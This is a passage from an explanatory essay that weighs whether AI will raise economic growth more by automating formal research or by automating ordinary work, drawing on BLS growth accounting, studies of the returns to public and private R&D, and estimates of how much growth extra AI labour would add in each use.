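# AI-driven economic growth from research and from wider deployment, and what the split means for takeoff speed

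## What does it mean to divide AI-driven growth between research and deployment?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could raise economic growth in two broad ways. It could do research, so that new drugs, materials, machines and algorithms arrive sooner. It could also do the ordinary work of the economy, such as bookkeeping, customer service and (with robots) manual labour, so that a country produces more with techniques it already has. Economists and AI researchers disagree about which will matter more, and their answers affect how fast they expect an AI transition to be and where they would look for its first signs.

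"Research" here means formal research, which is the work in firms, universities and government that official statistics count as research and development (R&D). "Deployment" means the use of AI to do or assist any other work in the economy. AI research is the part of formal research that improves AI itself, chiefly its algorithms. Chip research is a separate category because a better chip design has no benefit until a factory has made the chips.

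### Growth accounting

Economists divide growth among its sources with a method that Robert Solow published in 1957. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics sets out the current version in its handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology*. It starts from a production function, Q = A × f(K, L), in which output Q depends on capital K, labour L and a technology term A. The growth of A is then whatever the growth of the inputs leaves unexplained:

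growth of A = growth of Q − (capital's weight × growth of K) − (labour's weight × growth of L)

Each weight is an elasticity, the percentage change in output from a one percent change in that input with the other input held fixed. Statisticians cannot observe elasticities directly, so they use each input's share of national income, which equals its elasticity if markets are competitive and doubling both inputs doubles output.

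Suppose that output grows by 3 percent in a year, hours worked by 1 percent and capital by 4 percent, and that workers receive 60 percent of income and owners of capital 40 percent.

| Source | Growth | Weight | Contribution to output growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour (hours) | 1% | 0.6 | 0.6 points |
| Capital | 4% | 0.4 | 1.6 points |
| Total factor productivity | n/a | n/a | 0.8 points (the remainder) |
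| Output | 3% | n/a | 3.0 points |

The remainder is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the measured quantities of capital and labour do not explain. Labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, grew by 2 percent in the same year (3 minus 1). Capital per hour grew by 3 percent. Economists call that capital deepening, and with a weight of 0.4 it accounts for 1.2 of the 2 points. TFP accounts for the other 0.8. (The official method adds a term for changes in workers' skills and experience, which the example leaves out.)

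TFP's contribution of 0.8 percentage points is 27 percent of the growth in output and 40 percent of the growth in labour productivity. Anyone who quotes a channel's share of growth therefore needs to specify which measure of growth they are using.

TFP also reflects more than invention. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between uses among its sources, alongside technological change. Some research is also counted outside TFP, because the Bureau treats R&D and software as intangible capital. A deeper problem is that the method sorts growth into categories without identifying its causes. If someone invents a better machine and firms buy many of them, much of the resulting growth is counted as capital deepening, even though none of it would have happened without the invention.

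### The routes from AI to growth

The simplest way AI can drive growth is by automating ordinary production. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, treats output as the product of many tasks. Either labour or capital can perform each task, and the work goes to whichever is cheaper. As AI improves, machines take over more tasks from people, and the same workforce can produce more.

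The proceeds can then add to growth in another way, because a richer economy can invest more in data centres, robots and factories. In an ordinary economy, there are soon too few people to work with the extra machines, so each new machine adds less than the last. AI that can replace workers weakens that limit. This creates an economic feedback loop in which AI raises output or revenue, that pays for more chips, machines and research, and these allow more AI.

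AI can also do general research in fields such as medicine, energy and materials. Unlike a new machine, a new idea can be used by any number of firms at once, so a single discovery can raise productivity across a whole industry.

Finally, AI can do research on AI. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI systems, or more capable ones, which can then search for still better algorithms. This software feedback loop can start without new chips. A loop through chip research takes longer, because someone has to manufacture the improved designs. The strength of either loop depends on the returns to research, r, which is the long-run percentage gain in a technology from one percent more research effort. Doubling the effort on algorithms eventually doubles their efficiency if r is 1, and multiplies it by about 1.4 if r is 0.5.

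Each of these routes can run into a bottleneck, a slowly improving input or task that limits total output because nothing else can replace it. Economists measure this risk with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input replaces another. When the elasticity is below one, the scarcer input limits output. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5 across tasks, but note that published estimates fall both above and below one. At 0.5, if an economy starts with two equally important sets of tasks and one becomes ten times as productive while the other stays fixed, output rises by only about 80 percent. Even making the first set infinitely productive would only double output.

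### Where the line blurs

Software engineering is hard to classify because a programmer improving a bank's payment system does much the same work as one improving an AI company's training code. The AI company's work probably counts as formal research and most of the bank's does not, but the difference lies in the project's purpose and in the bookkeeping. An AI agent that can do one job can probably do most of the other. A company that sells such an agent therefore supplies both research and wider deployment, and its revenue figures won't show how much went to each.

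Learning by doing complicates the division in a different way. When workers on an assembly line find a better order for their steps, the plant's output per hour rises because of new knowledge that no research budget paid for. AI systems running the line would presumably make similar discoveries as a by-product of deployment.

Growth can also come from the spread of known techniques. When a hospital starts using a scheduling method invented ten years ago, it gains from old research, but only once it adopts the method. AI could speed up adoption without inventing anything, for instance by advising small firms that cannot afford consultants.

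AI-driven growth can be divided by whether the AI systems are doing formal research or something else when they add to growth. Under this rule, learning by doing and the spread of known techniques count as deployment, even though both show up in TFP. This split is more informative than tracing growth back to its origins, which would credit all of it to research because AI is itself a product of research.

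### How the dispute arose

The argument took its present form after the heads of three leading AI companies had described what they expected from very capable AI. In late 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that imagined millions of copies of an AI system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He made his most detailed predictions about biology and neuroscience. A few months later, in *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI compared AI to the transistor, a discovery that spread through almost the whole economy, but added that AI's effect on scientific progress "may surpass everything else". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has long described AI as a tool for science. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked him what he meant by "radical abundance", and he described fusion,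 better batteries and superconductors that would make energy nearly free.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett replied in 2025 in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. They took the three executives as examples of a popular view, that AI will affect the economy mainly by automating R&D, and called it influential but without rigorous economic support. They thought that automating all R&D and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they argued that R&D would not be the most valuable use of a technology capable of this, because it could also do most other jobs. As part of their case, they estimated that R&D accounts for only about 20 percent of US labour productivity growth since 1988.

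The critics' essay is right about what the executives emphasize but less precise on detail. It describes three of Amodei's five topics as R&D in biology, neuroscience and economics. The third is a chapter on economic development and poverty, and much of it concerns delivering health measures, improving economic policy and spreading technology. Amodei describes a "dream scenario" of 20 percent annual growth in developing countries, with half coming from economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the natural spread of technologies that AI has accelerated. The first half is deployment, while the second mixes research with the diffusion of its results. Amodei was also closer to his critics on the software feedback loop than their essay suggests. He says in a footnote that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that the effect will be smaller than readers might imagine because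 things other than intelligence will become the limit.

Epoch AI also changes Altman's wording slightly. It has him calling the effect on science "likely" to surpass everything else, but he originally said that faster scientific progress was "likely" and that its effect "may" surpass everything else.

Another objection is that none of the three was trying to apportion economic growth. They wanted to persuade readers that AI could matter a great deal, by whatever route. Amodei says he chose his topics for their potential to improve human life directly, and that the full list of applications also includes robotics, manufacturing and energy. A cure for a common cancer could be worth far more to patients than it would add to measured output, so someone can rank medical research first among AI's benefits without believing it will supply most GDP growth.

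This objection seems correct as a reading of the texts, but it doesn't weaken Erdil and Barnett's economic argument, which doesn't depend on the executives' views. Two of the three executives have since put more emphasis on deployment. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI companies should steer business customers towards doing more with the same staff, rather than only saving on labour. McDowell (2026) recorded Hassabis telling a Stanford audience that his old plan to "solve everything else" with AI originally meant science and medicine, but now extended much further, including to productivity.

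### Share, marginal return and trigger

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three questions: which channel accounts for more growth in total, where an extra unit of AI labour would add the most, and which channel would start an acceleration. Epoch AI's essay contains arguments on all three, and evidence on one can easily be mistaken for evidence on another.

A hypothetical economy shows how much research's share of growth can differ from its marginal return. In this economy, 990,000 workers produce goods and services and 10,000 do research. Labour productivity and the number of researchers both grow by 2 percent a year, and each 1 percent increase in research effort eventually raises output by 0.1 percent. Research therefore contributes 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, a tenth of the total.

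Now 10,000 AI workers arrive, each as good as a person. If they all go into production, labour there rises by about 1 percent, and with an elasticity of 0.6 output rises by about 0.6 percent. If they all go into research, they double the research effort, and output eventually rises by about 7 percent. Research accounts for only a tenth of the growth, but adding these workers to it raises output more than ten times as much as adding them to production, because the research workforce is so small that they increase it by a far larger proportion.

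The advantage of research shrinks as researchers are added. Another 10,000 AI researchers would add about 4 percent, and once research has grown roughly sixteenfold, adding more workers there raises output no more than adding them to production. The example also overstates the case for research, because the gains may take many years to arrive and the new researchers are assumed to need no extra laboratories or equipment. Adding one percent to each workforce, instead of the same number of workers, reverses the ranking, raising output by 0.6 percent through production and 0.1 percent through research. Amodei's essay is mostly about the effect of adding more. He asks what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are in each field, and compares a field short of other inputs to an air force that hires more pilots when it has run out of planes.

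A high marginal return isn't enough to keep growth accelerating. The 7 percent in the example is a single gain spread over some years, after which growth returns to its old rate. Korinek and colleagues build the same property into their model, where a one-time increase in research input raises the long-run level of ideas but not their long-run growth rate. Growth keeps speeding up only if the gains become further input, as they do in the software and economic feedback loops. A strong enough loop can produce explosive growth, which usually means output growing roughly 30 percent a year, about ten times as fast as today. In some models growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, so that output would become infinite in finite time. This is impossible in a real economy, so some limit left out of the model must eventually hold growth back.

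The channel that starts an acceleration may not supply most of the growth that follows. Suppose AI research sets off a software feedback loop inside a few companies. Measured output might hardly move at first, since the main product is better algorithms for internal use. Once those companies sell the improved systems widely, most of the growth could appear as automated production and new capital, and an economist working from national accounts would attribute it to deployment. The reverse could also happen, with revenue from ordinary office work paying for the chips on which AI later learns to do research. Forecasts of takeoff speed, the pace at which AI goes from modest to overwhelming effects, depend on which of these happens, and economists can't determine that from each channel's past share of growth.

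## How much of past economic growth came from research?

Erdil and Barnett begin their argument with an estimate that formal research produced only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. Other economists have credited research with about three times that share for the postwar decades. The estimates differ mostly because the economists count different things as results of research.

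### The estimate of one-fifth

Epoch AI sets out to explain growth in US labour productivity, which averaged about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Total factor productivity (TFP) grew by about 0.8 percent a year over the same period. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) attributes roughly 0.2 percentage points of that TFP growth to privately funded research.

Erdil and Barnett then add public research. It makes up only about a quarter of US research spending, but they expect its benefits to spread more widely. They take their estimate of its contribution from Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023). That paper, *The Returns to Government R&D*, at first attributed a quarter of TFP growth to public research, or another 0.2 points a year. This brings the total to 0.4 points a year, which is half of TFP growth and 21 percent of labour productivity growth.

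These inputs have held up well against the latest annual figures, in BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), which cover private business outside farming.

| Percentage points a year | Epoch AI, 1988–2022 | BLS, 1987–2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in labour productivity | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Capital deepening | about half of the total | 0.9 |
| – of which R&D that firms own | left out | 0.1 |
| Changes in workers' skills and experience | left out | 0.3 |
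| TFP | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| – of which private research | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| – of which public research | 0.2 | left out |

The difference in the first row means little. An earlier BLS table listed 2.0 percent for 1987–2022 and 1.9 percent for 1987–2023, so adding one weak year changed the figure. BLS also rounds each entry to a tenth of a point, which is coarse for an entry of 0.2. The row for R&D that firms own matters more, because Erdil and Barnett didn't count this contribution from research.

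### How BLS measures private research

The company that sold the first commercial statin, in 1987, made money from the drug. The company's trials also showed that statins were safe and reduced deaths from heart disease, and rivals used that knowledge to develop better ones. *R&D and Productivity Growth* (Sveikauskas 2007), a literature review by a BLS economist, uses this case to separate the direct return to research, which goes to the firm that paid for it, from the spillover to competitors, other industries and customers. The spillover can continue long after the first firm has lost the market. Sveikauskas put the direct return at about 25 percent a year and the total at 65 percent, which makes spillovers about three-fifths of the benefit.

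The 0.2 points that BLS reports within TFP cover only spillovers. BLS's *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) explains that the productivity statistics already count the labour and capital used in research as inputs. The cost of those inputs should roughly equal the direct value of what they produce, so only the extra benefit to others appears in TFP.

The direct return now appears under capital deepening, as the 0.1 points from R&D that firms own. Measuring the total effect requires adding the two, as BLS advises in *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. This raises the contribution of all research from 0.4 to about 0.5 points a year, or a quarter of labour productivity growth.

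The distinction also weakens one of Erdil and Barnett's supporting arguments. They point out that the US invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D, the same five-to-one ratio as in their estimate that capital deepening supplied 50 percent of productivity growth and private research 10 percent. But firms decide how much to spend on research by the return they expect to keep, and the 10 percent counts only benefits that went to others, so there is no particular reason for the two ratios to agree.

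To calculate the spillovers, BLS treats knowledge as a stock, much like a stock of machines. It adds up private research spending after adjusting for inflation. Spending on applied research joins the stock after two years and spending on basic research after five. BLS assumes that basic research never loses its value and that applied research and development lose 10 percent a year. The contribution to growth is then:

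contribution = rate of return × change in the research stock ÷ previous year's output

BLS sets the rate of return at 30 percent, based on many studies of industries, firms and individual projects. Its 2021 table, *Contribution (1987-2019) and Stocks (1963-2019) of Research and Development (R&D)*, shows the R&D stock rising from $2,677 billion in 2018 to $2,748 billion in 2019, in 2012 prices. Thirty percent of that $71 billion increase is $21 billion, or 0.15 percent of an output of about $14 trillion. This matches the contribution of 0.15 points that BLS reported for 2019.

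The result therefore depends heavily on the assumptions, above all on how fast knowledge becomes obsolete. At 10 percent a year, the applied part of the stock lost about $226 billion in 2019, and roughly three-quarters of the research that entered the stock only replaced what had dropped out. If nothing had dropped out, the same formula would have given about 0.6 points instead of 0.15. A rate of zero is surely too low, since plenty of applied research concerns products that nobody makes any more. But the statin case suggests old research can stay useful to society for a long time, and economists have no good way to measure the true rate.

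A different formula would also give a larger number. Dominique Guellec and Bruno van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie studied 16 advanced economies between 1980 and 1998 and found, according to BLS, that one percent more business research raised TFP by 0.13 percent. The BLS research stock grew by about 4 percent a year between 1987 and 2019, so holding that elasticity constant would imply a contribution of about 0.5 percentage points a year. BLS decided against this method because research stocks grow faster than output, so a constant elasticity implies that the return on each dollar falls steeply over time. BLS considered that fall artificial, though an economist who thinks discoveries are getting harder to make might consider it realistic.

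BLS has produced figures of this size for four decades. In *The contribution of R&D to productivity growth*, Sveikauskas (1986) estimated that R&D added between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the postwar period. But the later estimates use much the same method, so their agreement with his adds little independent support.

Single years are even less informative. In *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a series from the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, the direct contribution of R&D capital was 0.6 points in 2020, zero in 2021 and 0.3 in both 2023 and 2024. The series measures R&D capital per hour worked, so it rises sharply when hours fall, as they did in the pandemic, and drops when people return to work.

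### Public research

In 2012, BLS had little evidence about public research. It assumed a spillover return of 10 percent, a third of the private figure, because so much university and government research has no commercial purpose. If public research spending is a third as large as private spending and its stock grows in proportion, that return implies a contribution of only about 0.02 points a year. Epoch AI's figure is ten times higher and depends entirely on Fieldhouse and Mertens.

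Fieldhouse and Mertens try to isolate the effect of research funding from other influences on productivity. Governments may spend more on research when the economy is strong or when a technology already looks promising, so a correlation between spending and productivity would be weak evidence that the spending raised productivity. They collected Congress's research appropriations from 1947 to 2019 for the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. These agencies account for about 90 percent of federal research spending.

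They identified 257 large changes and read budget documents, committee reports, speeches and newspapers to find out why Congress had made each one. They set aside 46 that responded to short-run economic conditions, such as recessions and oil shocks. The remaining changes had other motives, such as putting a man on the moon or Nixon's "war on cancer". They then estimated what happened to productivity over the following 15 years, controlling for earlier trends in productivity, research and stock prices.

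After an increase in nondefence appropriations, TFP did not change significantly for several years, then rose slowly. By the fifteenth year, it was about 0.2 percent higher for each 1 percent that the appropriations had added to the government's stock of research. Some of this gain came from public infrastructure, which also tended to expand after such increases. With that part removed, the elasticity was 0.11 (95 percent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.15). The estimates for defence research ranged from −0.13 to 0.20 and were too imprecise to support any conclusion, so Fieldhouse and Mertens assumed it had no effect when they divided past growth among its sources.

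| Period | TFP growth (% a year) | Contribution of nondefence public research (points a year) | Contribution of public infrastructure (points a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1947–1969 | 1.98 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 1970–1989 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1990–2009 | 1.15 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2010–2021 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

Public research supplied about one-fifth of TFP growth over the whole period. The first version of the study put the share at one-quarter, and *Govt R&D Appropriations Account for About One Quarter of Business Sector TFP* (2023), a summary by the technology policy think tank ITIF, gives that earlier figure. The revision hardly affects Epoch AI's estimate, because 0.19 points still rounds to 0.2.

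The study is much stronger evidence than BLS had in 2012, but its result depends a good deal on the space race. When Fieldhouse and Mertens left out the late 1950s and early 1960s, the effect was only marginally significant. Their estimated return on nondefence research, 140 to 210 percent a year, is also very high. They suggest that the emphasis on basic research may explain the high return, since basic research receives 34 percent of federal nondefence research spending but only 6 percent of private research spending. Even if the true return were half their estimate, it would be far above the 10 percent that BLS assumed.

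Adding the public and private figures together risks counting some gains twice, as Sveikauskas noted in 2007. If a company develops a drug from a university's discovery, an economist can easily credit the same gain to both research budgets.

Neither BLS nor Fieldhouse and Mertens count research done in other countries, although US firms use it. This omission presumably lowers the estimate of one-fifth, because any US gain from foreign research is attributed to other causes. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, by De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, gives a rough idea of the possible size. It estimates that the worldwide gains from US nondefence public research are about twice the gains within the US. It also finds that most of the foreign benefit goes to poorer economies that are catching up, so the US may gain less from foreign research than other countries gain from American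 research.

### Accounts that credit research with most growth

Charles Jones of Stanford reaches a much higher figure by starting from a theory of growth. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), he assumes that long-run growth comes from ideas that researchers discover anywhere in the world, and that more researchers find more ideas. Research can therefore add to growth when a larger fraction of people become researchers (higher research intensity) or when the number of researchers grows with the population. Workers can also become more productive through education.

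In the working-paper version, Jones (2000) attributed 30 percent of US growth between 1950 and 1993 to education, 50 percent to rising research intensity around the world and 10 to 15 percent to population growth. Research intensity and population both raise productivity by increasing the number of researchers, so research's share by this estimate is 60 to 65 percent.

The 80 percent figure in the published article's summary is the combined share of research intensity and education, not research alone. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) attributes more than three-quarters of growth since 1950 to the same two factors.

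*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) updates the accounting to include the growth that came from people increasingly working in jobs that suit their talents. Jones still attributes about 20 percent of growth to population, but the remaining 80 percent or so is now split among better use of talent, education and research intensity, which leaves less for research than the earlier division did.

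This accounting assumes that research caused the growth, rather than testing whether it did. In Jones's theory, all productivity gains come from researchers' ideas, except those from education and, in the later version, the better use of talent. If a factory manager finds a better way to schedule shifts, the gain is counted as coming from research. Capital deepening isn't treated as an independent source of growth, because firms add machines in proportion to output.

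Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues make a similar assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). According to Epoch AI, they treat research as the cause of all TFP growth, and their figures then imply that one percent more research spending raises output by about 0.3 percent. Erdil and Barnett call the assumption unsupported. It is a reasonable simplification for studying how research effort and technical progress have moved together over decades, but the result is not evidence of how much TFP growth came from research, because the paper assumes that all of it did.

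Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the theory above) and Lawrence Summers ask what society gets back for each dollar it spends on research. They compare what a country spends on research with the growth it would lose if all research stopped. Clancy (2025), in *May 2025 Updates*, describes their argument as a thought experiment, with a baseline return to society of 67 percent a year.

In Fieldhouse and Mertens's data, government research spending has averaged about 1.1 percent of GDP since the war, and private firms have supplied 55 percent of all research spending, so the total has averaged about 2.4 percent of GDP. At a return of 67 percent, a year of that spending would raise output by 1.6 percent. US growth has averaged about 2 percent a year for 150 years (Jones 2023, *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*). A 67 percent return therefore nearly amounts to the claim that research caused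 most growth, which is roughly what the thought experiment assumed, so that premise matters a lot.

Better evidence for a high return comes from studies that don't make this assumption. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013), who used changes in state and federal tax incentives to estimate that private research has a 55 percent return to society. If firms keep about 25 percent, as Sveikauskas suggested, the spillover is around 30 percent, which is the rate BLS uses. High returns are therefore compatible with BLS's small estimate of research's contribution to growth. The stock of useful knowledge can grow slowly even when each dollar of research has a high return, because research is a small part of the economy and much of it replaces knowledge that has become obsolete.

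### Other causes of TFP growth

If Epoch AI's figures are right, research explains about half of TFP growth. BLS doesn't estimate the other causes separately.

The clearest number concerns the better use of people's talents. In 1960, white men made up 94 percent of US doctors, lawyers and managers, and by 2010 they made up 60 percent. As women and Black Americans entered these professions, employers could choose from a larger pool of talent. In slides on his growth accounting, Jones (2023) attributes 20 percent of the growth in output per worker over about fifty years to this change, and 40 percent of the growth in output per person. The 20 percent for output per worker is about as much as Erdil and Barnett credit to all formal research, and no laboratory had to discover anything for it to happen. (Some of the people who gained access to better jobs did become researchers, so the two causes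 overlap a little.)

Public infrastructure also contributed to growth. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that it added 0.33 percentage points a year between 1947 and 1969, but only 0.09 after 2010. They note that the highways of the 1950s and 1960s may have given productivity a large boost that can't be repeated.

There is wartime evidence of growth from learning by doing, but no national total. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite work by Ethan Ilzetzki on how factories learned to produce more when government orders pushed them to the limit of their capacity. Fieldhouse and Mertens think such gains during the Second World War may have lasted into the early postwar years, when TFP grew very quickly and neither public research nor infrastructure explains much of the growth.

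The spread of existing technology is easiest to see in poorer countries. De Souza and colleagues find that when US research appropriations rise by an amount equal to 1 percent of the federal research stock, foreign TFP is about 1 percent higher after 12 years. The results best fit an explanation in which countries read openly published science, import better equipment and skip older technologies. These countries gained without paying for the original research, so a growth account that included only their own research would attribute the gain to something else. Adoption and research are also hard to separate as causes, because a technology must be developed before it can be adopted.

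Management is the hardest of these to assess. Erdil and Barnett name it as one of the main causes of TFP growth besides research, but give no figure for it.

They also point out that TFP varies between times and places for so many reasons that research can't explain most of the variation. In the US, for example, TFP growth fell from 1.3 percent a year in 2000–2007 to 0.6 percent in 2007–2019, and from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025. The research stock changes far too slowly to cause such swings from one year to the next. The argument is good for short periods but weaker for long-run growth, because a steady contribution from research could still be large once temporary ups and downs cancel out.

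### Capital deepening as a result of research

Growth accounting attributes growth to capital even when firms bought the machines only because of research, as BLS acknowledges in its 2012 note. Capital deepening accounts for nearly half of US labour productivity growth, so the estimate of research's share depends heavily on how this growth is attributed.

A standard growth model gives one way to reassign it. Suppose that output per hour depends on technology and capital per hour, and that capital has a weight of 0.4. If technology improves, output rises, and people who save a constant fraction of their income invest more. In the long run, capital grows at the same rate as output. Writing g for the growth of output per hour:

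g = TFP growth + 0.4 × g, so g = TFP growth ÷ 0.6

Each point of TFP growth eventually adds about 1.7 points to labour productivity growth, of which 0.7 comes from the extra capital. The adjusted shares in the last column below come from applying this ratio to Epoch AI's published totals. Neither BLS nor Epoch AI has made this calculation.

| What counts as research's contribution | Points a year | Share of labour productivity growth | Share with the resulting capital included |
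| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private spillovers and public research (Epoch AI) | 0.4 | 21% | 35% |
| The same, plus direct returns to firms' own R&D | 0.5 | 26% | just over 40% |
| All TFP growth | 0.8 | 42% | 70% |

The bottom row is close to Jones's 60 to 65 percent, even though he studied a different period. Both calculations assume that research causes nearly all technical progress and that capital accumulates as a result. The estimates of one-fifth and two-thirds therefore differ mostly because of these two assumptions.

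Including the resulting capital makes sense if the question is how much slower growth would have been without research. With no new technology, each additional machine would have added less than the one before, and investment per worker would eventually have stopped growing. But someone still had to save the money and build the machines, so the adjustment doesn't suit a government deciding whether to subsidise research or investment, which needs to know what each does by itself. The adjustment would also raise the share of every other cause of TFP growth, including better management and better use of talent.

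In the actual US economy, capital grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2025, while output grew by 2.9 percent. Capital grew faster partly because computers became much better and cheaper. BLS estimates that the computer stock, adjusted for quality, grew by 14.3 percent a year between 1987 and 2024. Research on chips led firms to buy much of that capital, so the simple model probably doesn't give research too much credit here.

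The 70 percent figure is too high because it credits research with all of TFP, despite good evidence that other causes matter. But the 21 percent figure leaves out the direct return to firms, foreign research and all the capital that followed from new technology. Roughly 35 to 45 percent is a more defensible estimate of how much growth would have been lost without formal research, though a different assumption about how fast knowledge becomes obsolete could move it well outside that range.

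### Past shares and AI researchers

Research's share of past growth depends on how much research effort increased as well as on how productive it was. In the BLS formula, research's contribution is proportional to the growth of the research stock, which has been slow. Research takes up only 2 or 3 percent of GDP, and training a scientist takes many years. If AI systems could multiply research effort several times over in a few years, research's share of growth would rise even if each unit of effort achieved no more than before. Each unit might achieve much less, however, and we can't infer from the historical share how quickly the returns to research fall.

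Jones attributes much of past US growth to a rising fraction of people doing research. That fraction cannot rise forever, so he expects growth to slow unless something replaces this source. Epoch AI's figure doesn't imply such a slowdown. One candidate Jones names for the replacement is AI that assists or replaces human researchers, in which case the number of researchers would no longer depend on population size. An economist can accept that research supplied only a fifth of past growth and still think such AI would be a major change.

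The historical evidence is more useful for judging how long research takes to raise productivity. Fieldhouse and Mertens found no significant gain in productivity for several years after Congress increased research funding, and the gains were clearest after 8 to 15 years. Part of the delay came from the slow release of funds, since the government's research stock took 8 to 10 years to peak. AI systems doing research wouldn't have to wait for budgets in the same way, but they might still have to wait for clinical trials, new factories and customers to change how they work.

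We can also learn little from past growth about a technology that can do both research and ordinary work. Training more physicists in the US didn't make bookkeeping cheaper. With AI, research effort and the supply of ordinary labour could both expand much faster than they ever have.

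## Does extra AI labour add more growth in research or in ordinary work?

Besides citing research's small share of past growth, Erdil and Barnett compare elasticities to judge where AI systems would speed up growth the most. One percent more labour raises US output by about 0.6 percent. They think this is around five times the effect of one percent more research, which puts the research elasticity at roughly 0.12. They add that the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, and conclude that anyone who wants to create the most value should automate the work on which the economy spends the most.

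Epoch AI doesn't show how it arrived at the ratio of five, but the figure fits its other numbers. If research adds 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, and the research stock grows by about 4 percent a year, then one percent more research raises output by about 0.1 percent.

But one percent of all labour is about 20 times as much labour as one percent of research labour. The spending figure therefore weakens the case for deployment for someone deciding where to put a given number of AI workers.

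### Returns per dollar

To convert an elasticity into a return on each extra dollar, multiply it by output and divide by what the economy already spends on that input:

extra output per extra dollar = elasticity × output ÷ spending

Wages make up about 60 percent of output, so an extra dollar of ordinary labour yields 0.6 ÷ 0.6, or one dollar. If research labour costs a twentieth as much, or 3 percent of output, an extra dollar of research labour yields 0.12 ÷ 0.03, or four dollars. On Epoch AI's own figures, a permanent increase in research eventually returns about four times as much per dollar as the same increase in ordinary labour.

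This ratio overstates the return to research, because the 0.12 applies to an increase in the whole research budget, including laboratories, instruments and materials, while AI workers would supply only the labour. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) puts labour at around two-thirds of R&D spending in US and OECD data. If the elasticity for research labour is two-thirds of 0.12, the return falls from $4 to about $2.70.

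Other estimates of the research elasticity give higher returns. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an elasticity of 0.32 if research causes all TFP growth. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed the same data and got about 0.25.

| Source of the research elasticity | Elasticity | Output per extra dollar of research | The same, if AI supplies only labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
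| Epoch AI | 0.12 | $4.00 | $2.70 |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.25 | $8.30 | $5.60 |
| Bloom and colleagues | 0.32 | $10.70 | $7.10 |
| Ordinary labour, for comparison | 0.6 | n/a | $1.00 |

Equipment matters more as the number of AI researchers rises. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?*, built a measure of US research equipment for 1968–2019 and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8 between equipment and research labour. Since this is below one, a laboratory that keeps adding researchers without adding equipment gains less and less. Similarly, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that when AI speeds up the tasks people do, research output rises by less than that speed-up, because labour is only a fraction of research.

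Economists made the per-dollar argument about ordinary R&D long before the debate over AI. *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* compares a 30 percent social return on research with a 7 percent private return on capital, and concludes that the best level of research spending is more than four times the actual level. It compares research with capital rather than labour, but the result undermines the same inference, that an activity must be less valuable at the margin because the economy spends less on it.

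Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, does a similar calculation for a toy example in which the world spends $2 trillion a year on R&D and this raises productivity by 1 percent a year. Spending an extra $20 billion in one year raises that year's growth to 1.01 percent, which leaves everyone's income 0.01 percent higher from then on. With world output at around $100 trillion, that is worth $10 billion a year, so the extra spending pays for itself in two years. The example is optimistic because it assumes that R&D causes all productivity growth and that the gain never fades.

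Erdil and Barnett anticipate part of this objection. They accept that large benefits to others might explain why firms spend so little on research, but reply that TFP growth has many other causes. This is a good answer to the claim that research has the larger share, but it doesn't affect the return per dollar, because the elasticity of 0.12 already leaves half of TFP growth to other causes.

Their conclusion is more persuasive when AI labour is plentiful. Each doubling of research effort halves the return on further research relative to further production. If the return on research starts at 2.7 to 7.1 times the return on production, the advantage disappears once research labour is about three to seven times its present size. That would take AI labour equal to roughly 8 to 30 percent of today's workforce, all of it doing research. Additional AI workers would then add more to output in production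 than in research. AI that could fully automate research would probably pass this point quickly.

### AI labour equal to 5 percent of the workforce

The return per dollar also doesn't account for time, and research takes much longer than production to raise output. Suppose AI systems arrive that can do as much work as 5 percent of the US workforce, measured by wages, and the stock of ordinary capital doesn't change. If all of them go into production, output rises almost at once by about 3 percent (a factor of 1.05^0.6).

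The same systems would double research labour, since that is about a twentieth of the total. Economists usually predict the effect with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is TFP, S is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster discoveries come when more people search at once. It is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves. In the long run, the returns to research, r, equal λ ÷ β. Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 and estimate β at 3.1, so r is 0.32. Doubling research effort eventually raises TFP by about 25 percent (2^0.32 ≈ 1.25).

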